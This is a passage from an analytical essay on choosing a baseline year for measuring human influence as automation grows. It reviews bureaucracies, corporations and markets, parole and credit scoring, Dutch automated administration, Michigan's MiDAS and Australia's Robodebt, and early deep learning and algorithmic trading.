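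The reply doesn't work for news feeds and recommendations. A ranking system does only one task, but it can do it for a billion people several times a day. Its influence over what they read comes from that reach, and being able to write code as well would add little. Suppose, with invented numbers, that software chose 95% of the items people saw in their feeds in 2022 and chooses 97% now. An indicator with a 2022 baseline would show a loss of two percentage points in human influence, although people had already handed over nearly all of the choice by then.

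The reply is partly right even for feeds, because ranking systems could only choose among things that had already been made, and until recently people made nearly all of them. A late reference year therefore works for measuring what share of popular content comes from AI, but measuring who selects that content requires a year before about 2011. Similarly, for online shops, a 2019 baseline would work for measuring who writes the product descriptions, but it would be about twenty years too late for measuring who decides which products a shopper is offered.

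The reply cannot hold for every kind of influence. It concerns whether institutions still need people, so it applies to indicators such as employment or labour's share of GDP. But when a program blocks a customer's card in a shop, she loses some individual control, even though the program can do nothing else. To measure that loss, an analyst would need records of how banks authorised purchases before 1992.

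## Checking for earlier losses to bureaucracies, corporations and markets

Earlier losses are the influence that people lost before the reference year, much of it to bureaucracies, corporations and markets. The clerks who approved credit card purchases by telephone before Falcon gave customers little more say than Falcon's neural network did. They followed the bank's rules, the bank was a corporation that would outlast its staff, and the interest on the card depended partly on money markets that nobody controlled. A reference year before 1992 would therefore predate AI in card payments but still treat a good deal of lost control as normal.

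### How a decision leaves a person's hands

The German sociologist Max Weber gave the classic account of bureaucracy in *Economy and Society*, published in 1922, two years after his death. In his account, a bureaucracy divides its work into offices, each with a fixed area of authority. General rules set out how to handle each kind of case. Officials record their work in files, which their superiors check. An official owns neither the post nor its equipment, and eventually hands both to a successor. Above all, officials decide "without regard for persons", meaning that it makes no difference who is asking.

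Under an older arrangement, a villager who wanted help from the local magistrate could plead, call in a favour or suffer for an old grudge. When rules decide the case, only the facts they mention count. The official loses discretion too, like the clerks in the invented benefits office. Weber doubted that the minister at the top gains what the villager and the official lose, because a politician is an amateur who depends on trained experts and their files. Much of the control ends up in rules that somebody wrote years ago, and perhaps nobody now working there feels able to change them.

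A corporation takes decisions from individuals in a different way. Lawyers call it an artificial person, and an old definition in *The Corporation Is a Person* describes such persons as devised by human laws "for the purposes of society and government". Someone who runs her own shop owns the stock, signs the lease and chooses the opening hours. If she turns the shop into a company and sells the shares, the company owns the stock and holds the lease, which continues even if she leaves or dies. Shareholders elect directors, directors appoint managers, and managers instruct the staff. A large company may have thousands of shareholders, nearly all of whom take no part in daily decisions.

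American companies used to have less independence from the people behind them. Berk (2006), in *Corporate Power and Its Discontents*, explains that early in the nineteenth century states granted charters for particular public purposes, and a judge could ask whether a company had gone beyond its charter. From the 1830s, general incorporation laws let anyone form a company. The next change came through railway bankruptcies, which affected over half of the country's railway mileage between 1870 and 1900. When a railway defaulted, its creditors used to ask a judge to remove the managers. In 1884 the managers of the Wabash Railway went to court before any default and asked the judge to put them in charge of the reorganisation. Their lawyers argued that the railway was a natural entity whose value lay in its perpetual life, and that creditors would destroy this value by gutting the system. The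 court agreed, and other courts followed for the next two decades, leaving creditors with less say over a failing railway than its managers.

Prices work without anyone in charge. *Shoggoths amongst us* (Farrell, 2023) summarises the economist Friedrich Hayek's argument that a price condenses knowledge no single brain could hold. A company that makes car batteries needs to know what lithium costs, but doesn't need to understand lithium mining. Everyone who buys or sells helps set the price, but in a big market each person's effect is tiny.

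Suppose 10,000 farmers grow equal amounts of wheat, and the price rises by 2% for every 1% fall in the amount on sale. A farmer who holds back her entire crop reduces supply by 0.01% and raises the price by 0.02%, which is four cents on a tonne worth $200. She has almost no influence over the price, even though whether she keeps her farm may depend on it.

Markets also need categories, which particular people choose. In nineteenth-century Chicago, no one could have picked the price of wheat, but traders chose to sort grain into a few grades so that buyers didn't have to inspect every load. The owners of the grain elevators, where farmers sold their crop, could mix good grain with poor until the blend just qualified for a better grade. Farmers believed they were losing money to this system but found it hard to explain how, because the grades looked technical. They had less influence than the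 elevator owners, who knew how to use the grading scheme when the farmers did not.

### Attempts to count the shift

In *The Asymmetric Society*, the American sociologist James Coleman (1982) tried to measure the rise of organisations using two records from the nineteenth century to the early 1970s: the parties to cases in New York State's highest court, and the people and organisations on the front page of the *New York Times*. He compared natural persons with "corporate actors", a term that covers governments, businesses, trade unions and associations, according to a summary from the bookseller Woodslane. In both records, the share of persons fell and that of corporate actors rose.

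These counts are good evidence that organisations became more prominent in public life, but weaker evidence about influence. A front-page story about a strike may name a union and a company but no individual worker, even when the workers have more influence than usual. Names can also change while power stays where it was. A story about Andrew Carnegie in 1890 would count as one about a person, and a story about US Steel in 1910 as one about an organisation, although US Steel owned many of Carnegie's former mills. The court record is also unrepresentative, because a state's highest court hears only a small and unusual selection of disputes.

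A later count covers ordinary cases as well. SUNY Buffalo Law School's *Planet of the APs* (2005) reports a lecture by the law professor Marc Galanter, who used "APs" to mean artificial persons. Galanter said that individuals suing organisations made up about 40% of civil cases in US federal courts in 1970, and about 60% by the time of the lecture. Hadfield (2005), in *Exploring Economic and Democratic Theories of Civil Litigation*, gives a fuller breakdown that matches these figures:

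| Who sued whom | 1970 (estimate) | 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| An individual sued an individual | 15.4% | 9.3% |
| An individual sued an organisation | 41.3% | 60.5% |
| An organisation sued an individual | 17.3% | 7.9% |
| An organisation sued an organisation | 26.1% | 22.3% |

Hadfield counted a party as an individual if the court's database gave its name as one word, such as "Smith", and as an organisation if it gave several, such as "Smith Inc." She then checked samples against the court files. In cases that looked like one individual suing another, about 29% of the defendants were actually organisations, often because someone had sued an official in his official role. She corrected the 2000 figures for this. The 1970 files were not online, so for that year she had to assume that similar kinds of case contained similar errors.

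Hadfield also left out prisoners' petitions and the government's suits to recover unpaid student loans, because courts deal with most of these almost automatically. That is reasonable for a study of contested lawsuits, but it matters for a study of influence, since in nearly all the loan cases a very large organisation is pursuing an individual. Loan cases were rare in 1970. A rough calculation from Hadfield's percentages suggests that including them would raise the share of cases in which organisations sued individuals in 2000 from about 8% to about 18%, almost exactly the same as in 1970. The share in which individuals sued organisations would still have risen, but only to about 54%.

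Much of the rise came from laws that gave people new grounds to sue, though Galanter partly read it as a loss of influence. Civil rights cases were rare in 1970, but by 2000 they were the second most common type among the cases Hadfield studied, after commercial cases. Claims over disability and other benefits also grew as those programmes expanded. A worker who can take her employer to court for discrimination has more influence over the employer than one who can't. The count shows that people had more legally recognised disputes with organisations, but not whether they gained or lost influence.

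Federal courts also handle only about 2% of American litigation. Wanner (1974), in *The Public Ordering of Private Relations*, drew 7,800 cases from 1965 and 1970 from local trial courts in Baltimore, Cleveland and Milwaukee. According to *Afterword Explaining Litigation*, he found that businesses and government bodies were the plaintiffs in 58% of cases and the defendants in only 33%. A baseline for relative influence based on court records would depend on which courts the records came from.

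The outcomes of court cases are more informative than the number of cases. Hadfield cites an analysis by Theodore Eisenberg and Henry Farber of one group of federal cases, in which companies won 91% of the suits they brought against individuals, while individuals won 50% of theirs against companies. Galanter compared the courts to honest referees in a basketball game between a team of six-footers and an equally talented team of seven-footers. The taller team doesn't cheat, but its height gives it an advantage that shows over a season. Lawyers are part of companies' advantage in court. In Chicago, the share of lawyers' effort that went to companies and other organisations rose from 53% in 1975 to 64% in 1995, while the share for personal matters such as divorce, injury and criminal defence fell from 21% to 16%.

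Even the win rates can mislead, because some individuals sue to have their day in court and may pursue weak cases that a company would drop. The figures also omit many dismissed cases. The Chicago numbers are probably a better indicator of relative influence, because they measure a resource that helps whoever has more of it. However, they cover only one city and end in 1995.

None of this is much evidence about individual control. The long fall in self-employment is better evidence, since a self-employed person has no boss. In *White Collar* (1951), the sociologist C. Wright Mills estimated that about four-fifths of working Americans were self-employed in the early nineteenth century, a third in 1870 and a fifth in 1940. The first figure can only describe free workers, as more than a quarter of the American workforce was enslaved around 1800. Today the Bureau of Labor Statistics counts about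 a tenth of workers as self-employed, including owners of incorporated businesses. The definitions differ, so the series is rough, but no plausible adjustment would reverse a fall of that size.

Self-employment is only a proxy for control. A farmer in debt to the local merchant had no boss but might have had to plant whatever the merchant would accept. A driver who works through an app is usually self-employed, even though the app's owner may set the fares, while a salaried hospital surgeon may have a lot of freedom. Much of the fall in self-employment also happened because people left farming, often for wages they preferred. The series counts the people who had the final say over their working day, at least on paper, but does not measure how much they valued it.

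### States and corporations as artificial agents

Runciman (2023) argues in *The Handover* that people first handed control to artificial agents when they built modern states and corporations, from the seventeenth century onwards. An agent here is anything that can act in its own right. For example, when a government takes out a thirty-year loan, the state owes the debt, and taxpayers who were children at the time will repay it. The state still owes the debt even if no living person agreed to the loan.

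Runciman, a political scientist, takes the idea from Thomas Hobbes, who described the state in *Leviathan* (1651) as an "Artificiall Man". Hobbes thought groups were generally stupider than their members, and he wanted a mechanism that would function even with a fool in charge. For Runciman, modern states and corporations resemble machines because they can function whoever runs them. Unlike the Roman Empire's, their design can work in places as different as Denmark and South Korea. Their spread helped to bring about what he calls the First Singularity, after the futurists' term for the moment when AI transforms human life. Economic growth took off after millennia of near-stagnation, and life expectancy more than doubled.

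Henry Farrell, also a political scientist, and the statistician Cosma Shalizi likewise believe that the Singularity has already happened. They date it to the start of the Industrial Revolution, about two centuries ago. In a passage that Farrell quotes, Shalizi describes the market and bureaucracy as "vast, inhuman distributed systems of information processing". They emphasize what these systems leave out. A price, a census category and an opinion poll each reduce a complicated situation to something strangers can use by discarding most of the detail. Someone whose circumstances are among the discarded details may find that nothing she can say makes any difference.

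Runciman thinks states and corporations are agents, while Farrell says that markets and similar systems cannot make choices of their own, however much they may seem to. This disagreement affects what an analyst would measure. On Runciman's view, the obvious indicator is the share of decisions that belong to organisations rather than people. On Farrell and Shalizi's, it is how much of a person's situation can still affect the outcome. In the benefits office example, the number of claims that a claimant's explanation could change was an indicator of this second kind. The second kind seems more useful for measuring individual control, because nearly every important decision now formally belongs to some organisation, whether or not the people inside it are free to listen.

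Whatever they imply about how new AI is, neither account implies that the human share of influence fell much. Shalizi points out in *On Shoggothim* (2023), a post on the blog Three-Toed Sloth, that markets, corporations and states "actually run on human beings". Runciman agrees that they have never become fully independent of the people who make them up. A tax office in 1950 might have given its clerks no discretion, but it could not work without them. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence has kept institutions serving people, and two centuries of bureaucracy had not removed it.

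### What people gained

These institutions also brought gains, which a fair account should include. Farrell describes the older world as one of personal ties, in which you knew the people who mattered to you, even those you feared, such as the local lord who demanded tribute. Working with someone in a village twenty miles away could be impossible. Nobody in that world, including the lord, could have built a national railway or eradicated smallpox. Governments working together had eradicated smallpox by 1980. A child who survives because of a vaccination campaign has more control over her life than one who dies, even if she spends her working years following a manager's instructions.

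Organisations can also protect people from other people or other organisations. Dan-Cohen (2006), in *In (Faint) Praise of the Large APs*, replied to Galanter that unions, charities and government agencies have many of the same advantages in court as companies, and can use them on behalf of people with little money. He also argued that it is hard to tell who benefits when a company wins. A rich woman who wins against a poor man gets richer, but if the telephone company AT&T wins against him, the gain may go to shareholders (including pension funds), employees or customers. Dan-Cohen acknowledged that this depends on facts such as how widely the shares are held, and that the facts do not always support him.

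A worker who joins a union can lose one kind of influence and gain another. According to Berk, American workers disagreed in the late nineteenth century about how to respond to the new corporations. The Knights of Labor wanted to change the legal status of companies through politics. The American Federation of Labor accepted that capital had organised and concluded that labour must do so too. A worker who joined one of its unions gave up some individual control, because she might have to stop work when the others voted to strike, even if she disagreed. In return, she and her colleagues could bargain over wages that none of them could have changed alone. The 10,000 wheat farmers could do something similar by forming a cooperative.

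People can achieve more together without having a say in what they do. Runciman mentions the migrant labourers who built the stadiums for the 2022 World Cup in Qatar. Together they did what no individual could, but they had no union and little protection, and other people made the decisions. None of the three quantities measures this kind of collective capacity. Adding it to any of them would be a mistake, because an indicator of individual control that rose whenever a country built more stadiums would no longer measure control.

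### What had already fallen before 2012

Of the three quantities, individual control had fallen furthest, at least for free men who would once have worked for themselves. In the rough self-employment series, the share fell by about 70 percentage points from the early nineteenth century to today, and 60 of those points were lost by 1940. Self-employment was close to a tenth of the workforce in 2012, 2019 and 2022, so choosing 2012 over the later years accounts for almost none of the loss. It also leaves the indicator little room to fall. If AI ended self-employment altogether, the share would drop by about ten points, which a reader who knew only the 2012 baseline could mistake for a modest change.

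Using 1800 as the reference year would not solve this. The data are estimates, and the baseline would combine free farmers with married women and enslaved people. Women and the descendants of enslaved people have gained far more individual control since then, partly because bureaucracies and courts enforced new rights. An average over everyone might show a fall, a rise or no change, depending on how the analyst weights each group.

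Relative influence, by contrast, rose as more people gained the vote and as unions grew, then fell somewhat. American union membership, for example, dropped from its 1950s level to about 11% of workers in 2012. An indicator based on union strength would therefore correctly start near the bottom in any of the candidate years, while one based on the right to vote would correctly start near the top.

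A baseline is much easier to choose for the human share of decisions, because bureaucracies, corporations and markets had not reduced the share that people made. As far as these older institutions are concerned, any of the three candidate years would do. The one difficult case is the market price, which might count as a decision that no human makes. The analyst can avoid this difficulty by counting bids and offers, since people made all of those until trading software arrived. Scoring formulas and software are different, because they can replace a clerk as well as restrict what she can decide.

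## Checking for earlier losses to actuarial scoring and rule-based automation

Actuarial scoring means making decisions about a person based on a statistical score computed from how similar people behaved. Rule-based automation uses software that follows hand-written rules. Whether either counts as AI depends on the definition, but both took decisions away from officials and the people they dealt with, in some cases decades before 2012.

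### Burgess's parole score

In the 1920s, Illinois parole officials had to judge which prisoners would behave if released early. Ernest Burgess, a sociologist at the University of Chicago, thought past cases could help them. For a study published in 1928, he took the records of 3,000 paroled men, 1,000 from each of three state prisons, and sorted them by 21 factors, such as type of offence, number of accomplices, nationality and work record.

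Burgess then compared each category of men with the whole group. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 28% of all the men broke their parole, but only 15% of those who had held regular jobs. A regular job would then earn a point. Every category with a failure rate below the average earned exactly one point, however far below it was. Adding up a man's points gave his score, and Burgess counted the failures among men with similar scores. These are five of the nine groups for the prison at Joliet:

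| Points | Men who broke their parole |
|---|---|
| 16–21 | 1.5% |
| 13 | 8.8% |
| 11 | 22.7% |
| 7–9 | 43.9% |
| 2–4 | 76.0% |

An official with a new prisoner's file could add up his points and look up the failure rate of earlier men like him. The prisoner could do very little to change the result, because his offence and nationality were fixed and nothing he said at a hearing would earn him a point. About a quarter of the men in the lowest group kept to their parole, but the scoring gave a man no way to show that he would be one of them.

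Burgess tested the score on the same men whose records he had used to create it, which makes any score look more accurate than it will be on new people. Giving every factor one point limited this problem because it left him little to adjust. Such scores were still only moderately accurate. A later American version with 28 items had a correlation of 0.31 with success on parole, even among the 607 people whose records its designers had used to build it.

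In *Protecting the Public by Parole and by Parole Prediction*, Burgess presented parole prediction as a way to protect the public and called public opinion the final test of any policy in a democracy. Illinois began using prediction tables in the 1930s and was almost alone in doing so until about 1970. The federal parole board adopted a prediction score in the early 1970s, and by 2004 more than half of the states used one.

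Meanwhile, legislators were removing much of the decision that these scores were supposed to inform. In 1980 American parole boards could still choose when to release most prisoners. By 2012 boards decided the release of fewer than a quarter of the inmates who left prison, partly because many states had introduced fixed sentences. Neither the prisoner nor the board can change the release date under a fixed sentence, even though no score or computer is involved.

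### Experts against formulas

The American psychologist Paul Meehl's 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* compared predictions by experts, who weighed the facts of a case in their heads, with predictions by formulas, which combined the facts mechanically. In nearly all of the roughly 20 studies he found, the formula did at least as well as the experts. One of these was Burgess's study, for which three prison psychiatrists had also made predictions. They were slightly better than the score at predicting success but much worse at predicting failure.

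Later evidence mostly supported this. In 1996 William Grove and Meehl reviewed 136 comparisons of formulas and experts, mainly from medicine and psychology. The formula was clearly better in 64, the two were about equal in 64, and the experts were better in only eight.

Meehl also described a case in which a person should overrule the formula. A formula may correctly predict that a professor will go to the cinema most Friday evenings, but anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore it. However, experts tend to see too many such exceptions, and overruling a good formula too often makes predictions worse. Allowing very few exceptions may be best for accuracy, but exceptions matter most for individual control because they allow a person's own account to change the outcome.

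### The general-purpose credit score

Fair Isaac sold its first credit scoring system in 1958. Early systems were usually built for one lender from its own customers' records, so an applicant turned down by one bank might do better at another. In 1989 Fair Isaac introduced a general-purpose score that any lender could buy. It calculated the score from the files of credit bureaus, the companies that record how people repay their debts, based on factors such as late payments, the amount owed and the length of a person's credit history.

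Mortgage lenders began using credit scores in the 1990s. In 1995 Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies that Congress had created to buy mortgages from lenders, recommended the scores to the lenders they dealt with. Both also introduced software that combined an applicant's score with facts about the loan and recommended whether to accept the application. A loan officer could still approve someone with a bad score, but had much less reason to, because the bank might then be unable to sell the loan.

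Applicants with poor scores also lost the chance of a different judgement from another bank, since both banks probably looked at the same number. On the other hand, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 had banned lenders from considering sex, and a 1976 amendment added race and entitled applicants to reasons for a refusal. A woman whom a loan officer would have turned away in 1960 for being unmarried had more control over her finances under scoring.

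### From the official's desk to the designer's

Rule-based software can remove officials from routine cases. Bovens and Zouridis (2002), in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, describe how officials in two Dutch services first decided such cases in person, then worked through computer screens that restricted what they could enter and decide, and finally had no part in them.

Officials at first awarded student grants by personal judgement. They decided whether an applicant was gifted and poor enough, and sometimes had to guess the income of shopkeepers who kept no proper accounts. They might telephone students to ask how they were getting on. Their decisions could also be arbitrary. One girl got less than a boy would have because she could sew her own clothes, and a department head who saw a student arrive by car decided that the student could pay for his own education.

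Computers arrived in the mid-1960s, at first to store information and print decisions. But printing standard letters required standard categories, which required standard assessments and standard information from applicants. By the early 1980s officials mostly pressed a button to accept the computer's proposed decision. A 1986 law set out the assessment in great detail, and from then on staff typed in the forms and the computer decided, with a person considering the application only if the student objected. Bovens and Zouridis still class this as working through screens because people entered the data, but the human share of decisions had already fallen. Around 1996 the agency began another reorganisation, and students increasingly entered the data themselves.

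Speeding fines changed much faster. Until 1990 a Dutch police officer could let a driver off with a warning, a prosecutor could reduce the fine or drop the case, and a judge could consider the circumstances. The Netherlands then moved ordinary traffic offences from criminal to administrative law and built a computer system to handle them. A camera photographed the number plate, and a central agency's computers sent out a fixed fine. Prosecutors could no longer reduce a fine because a road sign was missing. At first the agency did not print its telephone number on the penalty notice.

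| Stage | Student grants | Speeding fines | Who has the discretion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials decide in person | Until the mid-1960s | Until 1990 | Officials, subject to their superiors and the courts |
| Officials work through screens | Gradually from the mid-1960s, fully by 1986 | From 1990 | Mostly legislators and the people who design the forms and software |
| Systems decide routine cases alone | Developing from about 1996 | Developing by 2002 | Legislators, system designers and programmers |

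Legislators gain discretion because they write, in advance, the detailed rules that software needs. Designers and programmers gain it because even a detailed law leaves gaps. They may have to define a vague term, or decide whether "income" in the tax office's database means the same as "income" in the grants law. Bovens and Zouridis mention a rule on students' travel expenses, where a court later rejected the interpretation that designers had built into the grants software. A programmer who misreads a rule affects every case, not just the cases one official handles.

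Ministers and politicians approved the new laws and paid for the computers, but according to Bovens and Zouridis, nobody explicitly debated whether the overall change was desirable. This resembles, on a small scale, what Kulveit and colleagues fear from AI. However, Bovens and Zouridis were writing about large agencies that process thousands of similar legal cases, and they left open whether the same would happen in work such as teaching, nursing and policing.

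### Michigan's MiDAS

Michigan gave software the power to accuse people of fraud. The 2008 recession had left the state's unemployment agency in debt, and in 2010 it owed the federal government $3.8 billion, according to the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024). In October 2013 the agency began using MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, to find discrepancies in claims, rule on fraud and collect the money.

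According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, MiDAS spread a claimant's income for a three-month quarter evenly across the weeks. Suppose a woman earned $1,300 a week for five weeks, lost her job, and truthfully reported no earnings for the remaining eight. MiDAS would spread her $6,500 over 13 weeks, or $500 a week, so she would appear to have hidden $500 in each week that she claimed benefits.

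The system then sent her a multiple-choice questionnaire and gave her ten days to answer. Certain answers led automatically to a finding of fraud. Failing to respond had the same result, according to Justia's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), although a person who had since moved might never have seen the questions. After a finding of fraud, MiDAS could take the claimant's tax refund and part of her wages. Penalties could reach four times the overpayment.

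Fraud requires intent, but MiDAS removed the investigator who would have asked whether the claimant meant to deceive anyone. Government Technology reports that MiDAS ran without human backup from 1 October 2013 to 7 August 2015 and decided cases dating back to 2007.

According to the district court's *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment*, an agency lawyer testified that he had advised against the decision trees used to find fraud, but his advice had no effect. The director switched off automatic rulings around August 2015, after staff warned that the system was finding fraud too often. The next month, a federal official told the agency that an automated system may not make such rulings. The agency disagreed, but the US Department of Labor formally found a violation that November.

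Later reviews measured the errors. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) gives the state auditor's figure for appeals, and Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports on the agency's first check of a sample. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) has the fullest count.

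| Review | Cases | Fraud findings that failed |
|---|---|---|
| State auditor, February 2016 | Findings that claimants appealed | 92% |
| First state review, December 2016 | Some of the 53,633 that MiDAS had flagged | 93% |
| Full review, August 2017 | 40,195 decided by computer alone | 85% |
| Full review, August 2017 | 22,589 that an investigator also handled | 44% |

In most of the reversals in the full review, the claimant had received too much money but had not intended to cheat. The software was therefore much worse at detecting fraud than at detecting overpayment. Accusations failed less often when an investigator was involved, which suggests that the human check helped. But the agency did not assign cases at random, so the difference may partly reflect different kinds of case. Even so, a 44% failure rate is terrible for accusations that a person had handled.

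The state overturned 43,928 fraud findings in all, according to the Small Business Association of Michigan's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned*. The Ford School notes that some of the people affected waited nearly nine years for a legal settlement. In a separate case, *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, cleared two of the agency's supervisors. It held that the procedures the four remaining claimants had received before losing any benefits had not violated clearly established law.

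### Australia's Robodebt

Australia made a similar mistake with a much larger number of people. Its welfare agency, Centrelink, pays benefits according to what a person earns in each fortnight, but tax records show income for a whole year. The scheme that became known as Robodebt bridged the gap by averaging:

apparent undeclared earnings = (annual income ÷ 26) − earnings reported for the fortnight

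Suppose a student earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year and claimed benefits for the other half. He earned A$13,000 that year, so the formula assigned him A$500 in every fortnight, including those in which he truthfully reported no income. If he could not explain the difference, Centrelink demanded money back. ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts* describes an analysis in which Peter Whiteford, a professor of social policy, found that almost no recipient with earnings had a completely stable income.

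Before Robodebt, officials averaged income only as a last resort. Meers, Durvasula and colleagues explain in *Lessons learnt about digital transformation and public administration* that a compliance officer used to ask the recipient for payslips, then write to the employer for payroll records. Guidelines allowed averaging only after the officer had tried "every possible means" of finding the actual figures. Robodebt made recipients find the evidence themselves, which might include payslips from six years earlier that nobody had told them to keep, and used the average if they did not supply it. Officers had managed about 20,000 investigations a year, but the department expected 783,000 in 2016–17.

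The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026) reports that between about July 2015 and November 2019, the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. These figures count debts with no proper legal basis, so they are not comparable with Michigan's error rates. Some of these people may have owed money, but averaging could not establish how much.

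Stopping the scheme took years, even though the weakness was known from the start. Government lawyers had doubted in 2014 that averaging was consistent with the law. Complaints surged in late 2016, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, began an inquiry. In April 2017 the Ombudsman concluded that the system complied with the law. That July, Meers and colleagues, who worked in the Ombudsman's office, still described the debts as accurate given the information the department held. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) later found that one official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman during the inquiry, and that another had misled colleagues who were preparing the original proposal for ministers.

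Individual recipients won appeals. The Federal Court notes that a tribunal rejected averaging in numerous cases while the government kept using it. A recipient who won regained control over her own case, but the rule still applied to everyone else. Legal advice that the government's own Solicitor-General gave in September 2019 finally ended the practice, and a class action followed in November. The government then cancelled the debts and repaid the money.

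A 2021 settlement added about A$112 million. After a public inquiry uncovered thousands of new documents, the court approved another settlement in June 2026, worth up to A$548.5 million including costs. In October 2026, Services Australia expected to start paying individually assessed claims in mid-2028, 13 years after the scheme began (*New robodebt class action settlement*).

### The case for scores and rules

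Defenders of these systems can fairly point to the flaws in the human judgment they replaced. The Dutch grants computer could not base a decision on who had been seen arriving by car, or pay a girl less because she knew how to sew. Bovens and Zouridis cite research by Marga Groothuis and Jörgen Svensson which found that decisions complied with the law much better when software supported them fully. Most errors occurred where the software gave only partial support and officials relied on it too heavily. A person at a screen may therefore be a worse safeguard than either an independent official or a well-designed system, which is consistent with the 44% figure from Michigan.

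Mortgage software is another example. In a 2002 study, Freddie Mac researchers compared the company's software with human underwriters on past loans to lower-income borrowers. The underwriters would have accepted about half of the loans and the software nearly nine-tenths, with fewer defaults among those the software accepted. Some people got a home because software had replaced an underwriter. The researchers worked for the company that sold the software, but their result is what one would expect from Meehl's comparisons.

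This evidence does not support MiDAS or Robodebt. The formulas in Meehl's comparisons were tested against what people later did, whereas neither government checked its averaging rule against claimants' actual weekly or fortnightly earnings before using it widely. Applying a rule consistently helps only if the rule is right, and scores can also be consistently unfair, as when Burgess's table gave a man a point for his nationality.

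Accuracy does not restore control either. Bovens and Zouridis warn that rigid software can be arbitrary because it ignores facts that any reasonable official would consider. They proposed hardship clauses, a right to have a member of staff assess one's case, and public access to the decision trees. Twenty-one years later, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made similar recommendations, including that people have a clear path to review and that the rules be published for independent experts to examine. Carney, in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, expects reforms since then to protect individuals better but do little about the structural causes.

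### What had left people's hands by 2012, 2019 and 2022

Officials had stopped making many routine decisions well before 2012, and the people being judged could usually only supply data or object afterwards. Centrelink, for example, had for years let recipients report their earnings online or by telephone, and software then set the payment. That part of the system worked without much controversy.

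| Decision | What the person judged could do | What the official could do | Change between 2012, 2019 and 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch speeding fine from a camera | Appeal | Nothing, unless the driver appealed | None |
| Dutch student grant | Object afterwards | Nothing, unless the student objected | None |
| Australian benefit payment | Report earnings, ask for a review | Nothing in routine cases | None |
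| Ordinary US mortgage | Improve the score, try other lenders | Overrule the software, at the lender's risk | Little |
| US parole, where boards still had a choice | Argue the case | Depart from the score | Little |
| Australian debt based on tax records | Supply payslips, appeal | Seek payroll records in 2012, nothing before most demands in 2019 | Averaging alone no longer enough by 2022 |
| Michigan fraud finding | Answer questions, appeal | Investigate | None between these years |

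Moving the baseline from 2022 to 2012 would capture almost none of the earlier loss in the first five decisions. A baseline with officials in charge would have to be before 1990 for Dutch fines, before 1986 for student grants and before about 1995 for American mortgages. For Australian debts, officials lost the decision and then regained some of it. A 2019 baseline would therefore make the return of human checks look like a gain over the normal level of influence, when it mostly restored what had existed in 2012.

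Michigan's row shows no change because MiDAS decided fraud cases without human involvement only between 2013 and 2015. Comparing any two of the three candidate years would miss this temporary change.

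## Testing 2012 and 2019 as reference years

The choice between 2012 and 2019 as the baseline makes little difference for routine decisions by officials. It matters more for employment, because American unemployment averaged about 8% in 2012 and under 4% in 2019. It also matters for anything that deep learning changed, because deep learning was barely used outside research in 2012.

### What AlexNet changed

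In the 2012 ImageNet contest, programs had to identify the main object in a photograph, choosing from 1,000 categories. Each program could make five guesses per photograph and failed if none was right. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a neural network, now called AlexNet, trained on about 1.2 million labelled photographs. It failed 15.3% of the time, against 26.2% for the runner-up.

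Neural networks had been checking card payments since the 1990s, but most image-recognition programs still relied on features that specialists had designed by hand, such as descriptions of edges and textures. AlexNet learned its own features, using 60 million adjustable numbers and two graphics cards made for video games. Researchers concluded that bigger networks with more data would do even better, and within a few years most of the field had switched to neural networks.

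Products adopted deep learning at different speeds. Google bought the Toronto group's company in March 2013, and by May it was letting people search their own photos for things like flowers without having labelled them. That feature didn't take any decisions away from people. Deep learning took longer to reach systems with more influence over people. YouTube's engineers described a deep-learning recommendation system in 2016, the year Google Translate began switching to deep learning. Speech recognition was an exception, since Android phones already used a deep neural network for voice search in 2012. An indicator of deep learning alone could therefore safely use 2012 in most areas, and probably 2014 as well.

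### What machines already decided in 2012

Financial trading has some of the best records of what older programs did. In futures markets, traders agree now on a price for something they will exchange later, such as oil or government bonds. Haynes and Roberts worked for the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates these markets in the United States. Their paper *Automated Trading in Futures Markets* (2019) sorted American futures trades by whether a program or a person had placed the order.

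| Type of contract | Traded by programs, Nov 2014–Oct 2016 | Traded by programs, Nov 2016–Oct 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign exchange | 82.7% | 84.4% |
| Share indexes | 71.6% | 73.7% |
| Interest rates | 66.8% | 71.2% |
| Energy | 57.5% | 66.5% |
| Metals | 54.1% | 67.6% |
| Agriculture | 48.5% | 55.5% |
| All contracts (sum of the groups) | About 65% | About 70% |

These figures start two years too late for a 2012 baseline. The CFTC's charts of individual contracts go back to November 2012, and Markets Media (2017) gives 12 November as the start of the first study period, so the series covers only about seven weeks of that year. Nearly all contracts became more automated over the next two years, so the shares in late 2012 were lower than those in the table. Even if the overall share was ten points lower, programs already did more than half of the trading.

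Share trading had also become heavily automated. In January 2010 the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates it, asked for public comments on high-frequency trading, in which programs buy and sell within fractions of a second (*Concept Release on Equity Market Structure*, 2010). Estimates from that time usually attributed half or more of American share volume to high-frequency traders. These estimates are rougher than the futures figures, partly because people disagreed about what counted as high-frequency trading. The Congressional Research Service's *High-Frequency Trading* describes a bill in the 2013–14 Congress that would have required the CFTC to define the term for the markets it oversees.

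Programs could also act faster than the people responsible for them. In August 2012, faulty software at the brokerage Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders in about 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $400 million.

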